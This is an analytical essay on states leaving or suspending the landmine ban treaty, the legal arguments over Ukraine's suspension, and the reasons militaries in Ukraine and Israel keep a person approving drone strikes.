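The ban does not cover mines that target vehicles (Delval and Rogers, *Legality and Reality*, 2025), so its members never agreed to give up anti-tank mines. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). At least 84 percent of them were civilians.

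Five members left the Mine Ban Treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. The dates come from the treaty record in the United Nations' *Chapter XXVI*.

| State | Ratified or acceded | Notified the UN | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 12 May 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
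| Estonia | 12 May 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 1 July 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 9 January 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 27 December 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

All five border Russia, and all but Finland had abstained in the 2024 vote on autonomous weapons. Estonia, in its notice in the United Nations' *C.N.360.2025.TREATIES-XXVI.5* (2025), blamed the war in Ukraine and asked for "the broadest possible flexibility of action". It argued that mines could help slow an invasion if the army combined them with other weapons. Poland told the treaty's members in June 2025 that "effective disarmament cannot be one-sided".

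That argument is weaker than it sounds, because Russia had never joined the treaty, so these states had already accepted one-sided disarmament when they joined. The difference was that they now thought a Russian attack was more likely. Legro's theory helps explain part of what happened. Finland was one of the last European states to join, after its armed forces had long counted on mines to defend a border of more than 1,300 kilometres. But the theory cannot easily explain why all five left within months of each other, since five military cultures are unlikely to have changed at once.

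Fear of Russia does not fully explain the five exits either, since Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty. After the exits, 162 members remained, according to DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026).

Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions, the first state to do so. It gave notice in September 2024, and its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined. Ukraine had not joined either, so it did not violate the convention when it began firing American cluster shells in 2023.

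### Why Ukraine could not simply leave

A member of the landmine treaty may withdraw with six months' notice, but under Article 20(3), a state that is "engaged in an armed conflict" when the six months end remains a member until the conflict is over. If Ukraine had given notice on 18 July 2025, the six months would have ended on 18 January 2026, but Ukraine would have remained a member until the end of the war.

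The five states that left had no such problem because they were at peace. If Russia had attacked Estonia in early December 2025, a few weeks before Estonia's withdrawal was due to take effect, the ban would have bound Estonia for the whole war. Because the clause prevents members from leaving in wartime, it encourages those that feel threatened and want to keep the option of using mines to leave early, while they are still at peace.

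Ukraine instead tried to suspend the Ottawa Convention. On 29 June 2025, its Foreign Ministry argued that Russia's mass use of mines had given the aggressor "an asymmetric advantage" and that the treaty restricted Ukraine's right to self-defence, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025). Parliament approved the suspension in July. Of the 334 members present, 299 voted for it and none objected, the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* reports. The suspension is to last until Russia's aggression has completely stopped, according to Babel's *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention*.

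In a one-sentence notice to the other members, in the United Nations' *C.N.385.2025.TREATIES-XXVI.5* (2025), Ukraine said it had decided to suspend the treaty "as of July 17, 2025", under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs how states make and end agreements. The notice is dated 18 July, so Ukraine suspended the treaty a day before formally telling the other members. The UN circulated the notice on 21 July.

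### Whether a member may suspend the ban

The treaty contains no clause on suspension. In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), Robert Kolb, a professor of international law in Geneva, examines the possible grounds for it. He accepts the principle that a state's right to leave a treaty includes a lesser right to suspend it, but argues that suspension must then meet the conditions for leaving, which would postpone its effect until the end of the war.

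The general law of treaties provides little more basis for suspension. A state may suspend a treaty if another member seriously breaches it, but Russia is not a member. A state may also suspend a treaty if compliance becomes impossible, but fighting without mines is still possible, even if it is a disadvantage. The other members could also have consented to a suspension, but they did not.

Ukraine's law invokes the remaining ground, a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. This ground applies only if the original circumstances were an essential basis of the state's consent, the change radically transforms its remaining obligations, and the parties did not foresee the change. Kolb thinks Ukraine has an arguable case, because it may have joined the mine ban treaty on the assumption that it would never face an invader who used mines freely. But he notes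 that no international tribunal has accepted this ground since the Vienna Convention came into force.

Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) goes further and argues that Article 62 does not apply to armed conflict. That view is easier to defend for a treaty about how states fight than for one about which weapons they own, and the landmine treaty covers both. The best argument against Ukraine comes from Article 20(3), because its drafters foresaw that a member at war might want to be free of the ban and decided that it would have to wait until the war ended.

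Ukraine's timing is also a problem. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that invokes Article 62 must notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, give them at least three months to object. This may be why Austria, Belgium and Switzerland objected on 17 October, one day before three months had passed since the notice. Norway and Colombia objected later. According to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025), the members affirmed in December 2025 that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". They asked Ukraine to continue a cooperative dialogue and announced no penalty.

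Kolb concludes, with some doubt about Article 62, that the ban still binds Ukraine, and on the available arguments he is right. Politically, though, Ukraine has abandoned the ban for the duration of the war, while keeping the option to return to it.

Ukraine may have used anti-personnel mines before it suspended the Mine Ban Treaty, in which case the suspension partly gave legal cover to an existing practice. According to Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (2026), Ukraine promised in 2023 to investigate a serious allegation that its forces had used mines the year before, but has given no update. The United States announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024. Global Issues' *Landmine casualties hit four-year high as treaty setbacks deepen* (2025) describes signs that Ukraine used mines in 2024 and 2025, some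 apparently dropped by drones, though the extent is unclear.

### How human control compares

A requirement for human control resembles the submarine rules more than the gas ban. Armies could obey the gas ban by leaving the weapon in storage, while the submarine rules let navies use submarines only if they gave up what made them effective. Requiring that an operator be able to call off an attack also makes a drone less effective, because the drone then depends on the radio link that the enemy is jamming.

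The comparison has limits. A submarine captain who surfaced risked the lives of his whole crew, whereas a drone pilot who turns back because she cannot identify a truck usually loses a drone at most. With a fibre-optic cable, she can obey the rule despite jamming. Obeying it therefore usually puts much less at risk for her than it did for him, unless a target she lets go is about to kill soldiers on her own side.

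"Human control" is also vaguer than a ban. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that "no gas" works as a limit because it is simple, while "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and when. "Appropriate human involvement" is like "some gas", and it could erode in the way "military objective" did. A person might approve an attack on one truck, later on a convoy, then on any vehicle on a certain road, and eventually on a sector of the front for the whole night, and at each stage an official could truthfully say that a human made the decision.

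Fixed limits on area and time would make this kind of weakening easier to notice. But the submarine rules were precise too, and governments got around them by adding exceptions. The first exception to a rule on drones would probably be for when jamming cuts the operator's link, and at the front in Ukraine that exception could cover a large share of attacks.

Breaches of the older limits were comparatively easy to discover. Gas leaves burned lungs and blistered skin, survivors can describe a torpedo that came without warning, and deminers can dig up a mine. A drone's wreckage rarely shows whether a person approved the target; the Russian drone without an antenna in Zaporizhzhia was an exception. An army that has kept its promise would also struggle to prove it without revealing its drones' settings and flight records to the enemy.

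Reciprocity did much to keep gas out of the fighting between Britain and Germany in the Second World War. Each could expect to learn of a gas attack at once and had gas to use in reply. Reciprocity would be weaker if Ukraine and Russia promised each other to keep a person in the loop, because neither could tell from day to day whether the other was complying. Each would suspect a violation after an unusually accurate attack through heavy jamming. Ukraine can still keep people in control for reasons of its own, but it cannot count on Russian restraint in return.

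For the same reason, it would work badly here to copy the condition that made the gas ban acceptable to many governments, which promised not to use gas unless the enemy used it first. If Ukraine made such a promise about autonomous drones, it could immediately consider itself released by citing the attack in Zaporizhzhia. Russia could do the same by citing the reported "Terminator" test.

If Legro is right about military culture, the habits of drone units and targeting staffs are better evidence of what will last than a government's votes at the UN. Some are worrying. Ukraine's published system for ranking drones rewards hits, and an Israeli source said that targeting staff felt judged by how many targets they produced. Promoting people for such results teaches them to see a careful check as a delay. Lawyers in Ukraine's drone forces helped write guidelines on human control, which might shape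 habits if commanders train crews to follow them. Taiwan has yet to build its large drone force, so its first exercises could accustom crews to calling off an attack when they are unsure of the target.

The landmine treaty also leaves the drafters in Geneva with an awkward choice about withdrawal. If a protocol on autonomous weapons lets members leave in wartime, it will lapse when soldiers most want to ignore it. If it forbids wartime withdrawal, as the landmine treaty does, threatened states may refuse to join or may leave at the first sign of danger. Kolb raises the same worry about future humanitarian treaties generally. Drafters could reduce the problem by writing limits that an army under attack could follow, such as a maximum area and time for any search. A government that expects it can follow such limits while fighting has less reason to withdraw before the war starts.

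## Why people still make the final decision to strike

Ukrainian soldiers said in October 2026 that people still decide whether to attack, and the Israeli military says that a commander approves every strike. Both militaries might do this even if they had never promised to. A commander may want a person to check each target because the software is poor, she fears for her own troops, a supplier insists on it, or somebody could go to prison. Where human approval would last, and what would end it, depends on which of these reasons applies.

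| Possible reason | Where people should keep deciding | What should end it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable software | Wherever targets are hard to identify | Better software |
| Fear of hitting one's own troops | Near one's own positions | A reliable way to mark or track them |
| Conditions set by allies | On weapons that allies supply or pay for | Domestic production, or a change of government abroad |
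| Refusals by technology companies | Where the company is hard to replace | Another supplier |
| Fear of prosecution | Where a court has jurisdiction and records exist | Immunity or secrecy |
| A promise | Wherever the promise applies | A decision to drop or reinterpret it |

### Software that cannot tell friend from enemy

In March 2025 CSIS concluded that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine, mainly because the technology was immature. Sensors failed in bad weather, software lost track of fast-moving or camouflaged targets, and both armies put out decoys such as inflatable tanks. CSIS also warned that operators cannot see how the models produce their results, which makes the results unpredictable in combat.

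CSIS defined autonomy strictly, as a system's ability to achieve goals with little supervision in complex and unpredictable environments. A much cruder weapon can still be autonomous. A drone that dives at the first warm object in a field selects and attacks a target without a person. Ukrainian engineers had built something like it by 2024, if the account of the "Terminator" test is true. Immature technology therefore better explains why Ukraine had no good autonomous weapons than why it had hardly any at all.

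The people CSIS interviewed wanted to automate everything from gathering intelligence onwards and limit human input to the decision to attack. They did not expect better software to remove the person entirely, which suggests that distrust of the software was not their only reason for keeping a person involved. This is only a statement of intent, however, and CSIS thought the human role could later shift towards "higher-level supervision".

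By late 2026 the finding was only half true. Software had become much better at finishing an attack, as six of seven teams showed in the September trials. According to LB.ua, the Khartiia brigade says its Bumblebee drones can pick a particular target out of a database and work with or without a pilot, even under jamming. But there is still little published evidence on how well software identifies targets, and the trials apparently did not test this. Labelling a figure "infantry" does not establish which side the soldier is on, and the Ukrainian and Russian armies still drive many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles.

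*Human vs. Machine*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, also describes full autonomy as rare. It reports that most systems use autonomy for the final dive, for flying through jamming or for avoiding collisions, and seldom for choosing targets. This could be because identification is now the main technical obstacle, because the army obeys a rule against letting drones choose their own targets, or both.

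### Fear of hitting one's own troops

Even without a treaty, commanders have a reason to keep people in control, because they fear killing their own soldiers. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both men aboard. The software had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot killed a US Navy pilot. A Pentagon advisory panel later recommended more control by operators, although a human crew had made the mistaken decision to fire on the Tornado.

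At the front in Ukraine, small groups of soldiers from both sides may occupy neighbouring tree lines, and a drone that searches the area for ten minutes could find soldiers from either side. The drones in the reported "Terminator" test flew to the Russian positions before they began to search, as would be expected if the people running the test were worried about hitting their own soldiers.

According to CSIS, Ukraine's long-term plan includes a live map of friendly and enemy movements that every autonomous system can read. If the map works, commanders will have less reason to fear for their own troops and may decide they no longer need the operator. But the map would not protect civilians, such as a family driving out of a village, because it would not show them.

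Fear of hitting one's own troops also cannot explain why people approve strikes far behind enemy lines. The Hornet attacks trucks far beyond the front, where there are hardly any Ukrainian soldiers. If UNITED24 Media is right that an operator approves each of those targets, there must be another reason. It may be a rule or concern for civilians on the road. It may also be that the operator has a satellite link and doesn't want to waste the drone on a vehicle that is already wrecked.

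### Conditions set by allies

Suppliers attach conditions to weapons. When the United States sent Ukraine cluster shells in 2023, Ukraine gave written assurances that it would not fire them into urban areas and would record where it used them. In May 2024, Washington held back a shipment of 2,000-pound bombs because it objected to Israel's plans for Rafah, a crowded city in southern Gaza. These conditions covered which munitions were used and where, but not who or what selected the target.

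It is unclear whether any donor requires human approval as a condition of supplying guided drones. Such a requirement could be in a contract, an export licence or a confidential assurance between governments. Company announcements describe the product and its price, so they are poor evidence of what these agreements contain.

Until recently, a formal condition from allies would have applied to few Ukrainian drones, because 96.2 percent of the drones Ukraine used in 2024 were made in Ukraine, according to CSIS. Germany has since begun to pay for Ukrainian-made drones such as the Shrike, which gives it some say over them if it wants it. Researchers could test allies' influence by comparing the software settings on a drone that Germany pays for with those on the same model bought by a Ukrainian brigade. If only the German-funded drone requires an operator's confirmation, Germany is probably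 the reason.

Informal pressure from arms suppliers is easier to document than formal conditions. A lawyer at Ukraine's Defence Ministry has said that the country's report on humanitarian law shows partners they can rely on Ukraine, so the ministry evidently believes that its conduct affects its supply of weapons. That belief could keep people in the decision to strike even if no supply agreement requires it. It would be weaker in a government that made its own weapons or expected its allies to overlook its conduct.

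### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Technology companies can also refuse to supply an army. The best-documented refusal in these wars is Microsoft's decision in September 2025 to cut off some services to Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit.

That May, Microsoft (2025) had announced that an earlier review, which included interviews with dozens of employees, found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI services to target or harm people in Gaza. In August the Guardian and its Israeli partners reported that Unit 8200 had been storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe since 2022. Intelligence sources quoted in Lawfare said the unit had turned to Microsoft because its own systems could not cope with the calls of a whole population. The Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on the company's servers by July 2025.

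Microsoft ordered a second review. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025), Microsoft president Brad Smith told employees that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting and had disabled certain subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. SecurityWeek made a stronger claim, that the review had determined the military was using Microsoft's products to help carry out mass surveillance. Smith's wording is safer to rely on because the reviewers looked only at Microsoft's own business records. They could see how much storage the unit used but did not open its files.

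Microsoft made the decision because of mass surveillance of civilians, which its terms of service forbid. Smith did not mention how the Israeli military approves strikes. Israeli analysts use intercepted calls, among other data, to build a case against a person, so losing the archive could have affected targeting. Microsoft did not say that it had, and it left the military's targeting procedure alone.

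Microsoft's terms require customers to put in place "human oversight" of AI, according to the company's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, its final account from June 2026. Enforcing this would be difficult. Microsoft would have to examine how a customer works to learn whether an officer spends 20 seconds or an hour on a target, and it refuses on principle to look at a customer's content in such an investigation.

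The cut-off did not stop the unit for long, if at all. According to GeekWire, the Guardian's sources said the unit had moved the data in early August, about seven weeks before the cut-off, and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. An Israeli military radio journalist reported that the unit had prepared for the ban and was still operating, according to All Israel News. Microsoft kept selling the Defence Ministry other software, cloud and AI services.

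The longer-term effects were commercial. The head of Microsoft's Israeli branch left in May 2026. Ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* attributes the departure to what a review found about the branch's links with the security establishment. By then, Israeli defence units had moved much of their cloud use to Amazon and Google, and the ministry's next contract with Microsoft was likely to be smaller, according to a daily.dev summary of a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes.

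Israel had negotiated different terms with those two companies. Their $1.2 billion cloud contract reportedly included a secret code, which Israel wanted because it feared foreign law enforcement might obtain its data. According to the Guardian's account, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the arrangement would have required the companies to sidestep legal obligations in other countries. After seeing one supplier withdraw, a customer will look for contracts that make withdrawal harder.

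Microsoft has since promised stricter reviews before it signs national-security contracts and a way for employees to report concerns anonymously. These changes might prevent a similar arrangement with another army, but nothing suggests that the cut-off led anyone in Israel to examine targets more carefully.

Drone makers in Ukraine are even less vulnerable to a supplier's refusal. They build on open-source vision and autopilot software and run it on cheap chips, so no single company could withdraw what they need. Some suppliers insist on human control, but a brigade that disagreed could buy from someone else. Quantum Systems, a German company with more than 500 reconnaissance drones in Ukraine, told CSIS that final decisions should stay with people.

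### Fear of prosecution

An officer who approves a strike leaves a record that prosecutors can use, which can work for or against human control. If she expects to answer for the strike, she has reason to check the target and write down why she approved it, but also to prefer a system in which nobody in particular made the choice. Most war crimes require intent or knowledge, so it would be hard to convict a commander who sent a drone to search a stretch of road and did not know that it would attack a bus.

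Governments have worried about prosecution. Ukraine joined the International Criminal Court on 1 January 2025, but declared that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals. If fear of the court had kept pilots in the decision to strike, their role might have shrunk after that, but the Defence Ministry repeated in September 2026 that a human decides. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because Ukrainian courts can still try Ukrainian soldiers and lawyers dispute how much the declaration protects them.

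The International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister in November 2024, although Israel is not a member of the court. In January 2025, after a reservist on holiday had to leave Brazil to avoid an investigation, the Israeli military restricted what journalists could publish about soldiers' identities. It is not known whether the legal danger has also affected how long analysts spend on a target.

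### Weapons aimed at machines and weapons aimed at people

Armed forces accepted autonomy in air defence long before they considered it for attacks on trucks. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has protected American warships since 1980, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without an order for each shot. According to The Cipher Brief, the US directive on autonomy in weapons makes special provision for supervised systems like this in time-critical defence. This suggests that armed forces hand decisions to machines first where civilians are least at risk.

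| Weapon | Intended target | Who could die by mistake | Human approval of each attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Missiles and aircraft close to a ship | Aircrews, passengers | Not needed in automatic mode |
| Harpy | Radars | People near the radar | None |
| Octopus interceptor | Russian attack drones | Friendly aircrews, people under the wreckage | Not required by design, according to The Cipher Brief |
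| LITAVR interceptor | Drones and other aircraft | Friendly aircrews, people under the wreckage | Operator must confirm |
| Hornet | Trucks on supply routes | Other drivers, people nearby | Operator approves, according to UNITED24 Media |
| "Terminator" quadcopters | Soldiers and vehicles | Anyone in the search area | None, in one reported test |

Whether anyone is inside or beside a target matters more than whether the target is a machine. An attack on a truck usually kills the driver, but an attack drone has nobody aboard. If an Octopus destroys the wrong drone over an empty field, the army loses only equipment.

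The skies over Ukraine are also unusually safe for using interceptors. The country closed its airspace to civilian flights on the day of the full-scale invasion, so there are no airliners to mistake for a Shahed drone. Where civilian aircraft are flying, air defence can be as dangerous to civilians as any other kind of attack, whether or not a person makes the decision. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser, the USS *Vincennes*, mistook an Iranian airliner over the Gulf for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

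Low risk to civilians cannot fully explain why armed forces accepted autonomous air defence. They also accepted landmines, whose recorded victims are mostly civilians, because mines were simple and useful. Autonomous air defence was also simple and useful, because a missile is easy to pick out against an empty sky and arrives too quickly for people to discuss whether to fire. Safety, technical ease and lack of time all favoured it, so the existence of the Phalanx does not show which mattered most.

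Ukraine's interceptor drones are more informative because they pose little risk to civilians and the operator's role varies. Interceptors accounted for nearly 30 percent of Ukraine's aerial kills by August 2026 and reached success rates of up to 95 percent with help from AI, according to UNITED24 Media. In June 2026, Fedorov announced an interceptor that had already passed a combat test in the Kharkiv region. Its operator gives the order to strike at the start and the drone does the rest, according to RBC-Ukraine.

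The company F-Drones has a person make the decision at a later point in the attack. Its LITAVR drone takes a target's coordinates from a radar, takes off, catches up with the target and locks on by itself. A few hundred metres away, it slows down and follows the target until the operator clicks "Intercept". In July 2026, RBC-Ukraine described the drone as fully autonomous in flight, with the operator clicking once to launch it and once to confirm the interception. This is the manufacturer's account, and the drone had not yet been through combat trials. If the account is accurate, the engineers deliberately made the drone wait for a person when its software could have continued without one.

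That pause is some of the best evidence that people still make the final decision partly because of a rule or an expectation, and not only because of technical limits. UNITED24 Media describes a ministry rule that requires a person to verify targets in the final stages of interception, which is where F-Drones put the second click. The company may have wanted to satisfy the ministry, and it may also have wanted to prevent friendly fire, since Ukrainian helicopters and drones use the same airspace.

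The Cipher Brief describes the Octopus as designed to detect and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. This conflicts with the reported rule, unless the ministry treats the Octopus as an exception or units keep an approval step that the design does not need. Neither source is strong evidence of how soldiers use the weapon, because one is an opinion piece and the other reports the rule secondhand.

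Faster drones will leave operators less time for the second click. *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production* (Katola, 2026) reports that Russia's faster drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds. At 600 kilometres an hour, a speed reported for jet-powered Shaheds, a drone covers a kilometre in those six seconds. If an interceptor's operator hesitates for ten seconds, an ordinary Shahed flying at 180 kilometres an hour gets 500 metres closer to the city, and a jet-powered one gets almost 1.7 kilometres closer. The interceptor also has to keep up with the jet-powered drone while the operator decides.

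### Telling a promise from a technical limit

People's role in the decision to strike should shrink as the software improves if poor technology is what keeps them there, but not if a promise does. Both explanations predict the same behaviour until the software is good enough that a commander would be tempted to let it decide.

Suppose a commander plans 100 drone attacks. The software alone would hit the wrong thing 20 times. Requiring an operator's approval would reduce that to 5, but 10 targets would escape because the radio link sometimes drops before the operator answers. The commander considers one wrong attack as bad as two escaped targets, so the 15 wrong attacks that approval prevents would be as bad as 30 escapes, and approval causes only 10. She would therefore keep the operator even if her government had made no commitment to human control.

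Then the software improves, so that it makes 4 mistakes alone and 1 with approval. The operator now prevents 3 wrong attacks, worth 6 escaped targets, and still costs 10. A commander who cares only about results drops the operator at this point, while one who is bound by a rule keeps her. More generally, the first commander wants approval as long as

(a − b) × w > c

where *a* is the number of wrong attacks without approval, *b* the number with it, *w* how many escaped targets she thinks one wrong attack is worth, and *c* the number of targets that approval lets escape. A promise shows its strength only after this inequality has ceased to hold.

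Several things besides the software can move that point. Better radio links reduce *c*, and keeping a person in the loop may then have no drawback. Molloy describes how FPV drones have moved from analogue video to frequency-hopping digital links, and how their control signals have spread across more bands than jammers can cover. If human approval survived the arrival of better software, an observer might credit the promise when better radio links were the reason. Faster targets, such as the jet-powered Shaheds, raise *c*. And *w* depends on whose lives the commander counts. If she counts only her own soldiers, a good map of their positions may be enough for her to drop the operator.

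Human approval also takes little labor when there is time for it. The Avengers platform, which searches Ukrainian drone and camera footage, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief. Spending one minute on each would take 200 hours, or five people working 40-hour weeks, and five minutes on each would take 25 people. Ukraine's army is large enough to spare them, so its use of people to validate those targets is weak evidence of a commitment to human control.

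Hit rates show how often a drone hits what it aimed at, but *a* and *b* depend on how often it aims at the wrong thing, and Ukraine has not published figures for that. For attacks on the ground, it is therefore impossible to tell whether the software is reliable enough that a commander would drop the operator. The fact that operators are still used does not yet show that they are kept because of a promise.

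The Israeli testimony comes closer to testing the technical explanation. If the officers who described Lavender are right, the army stopped reviewing targets carefully once an internal check had convinced it that the software was good enough. The explanation predicts this, although the army formally kept its rule that a person approves each target.

Taiwan could eventually provide a comparison, because it has apparently made no specific promise on human control. If its drone crews still approve each attack after their software has become reliable and jamming has made approval difficult, the reason must be something other than a public commitment. One possibility is an American design with a built-in confirmation step.
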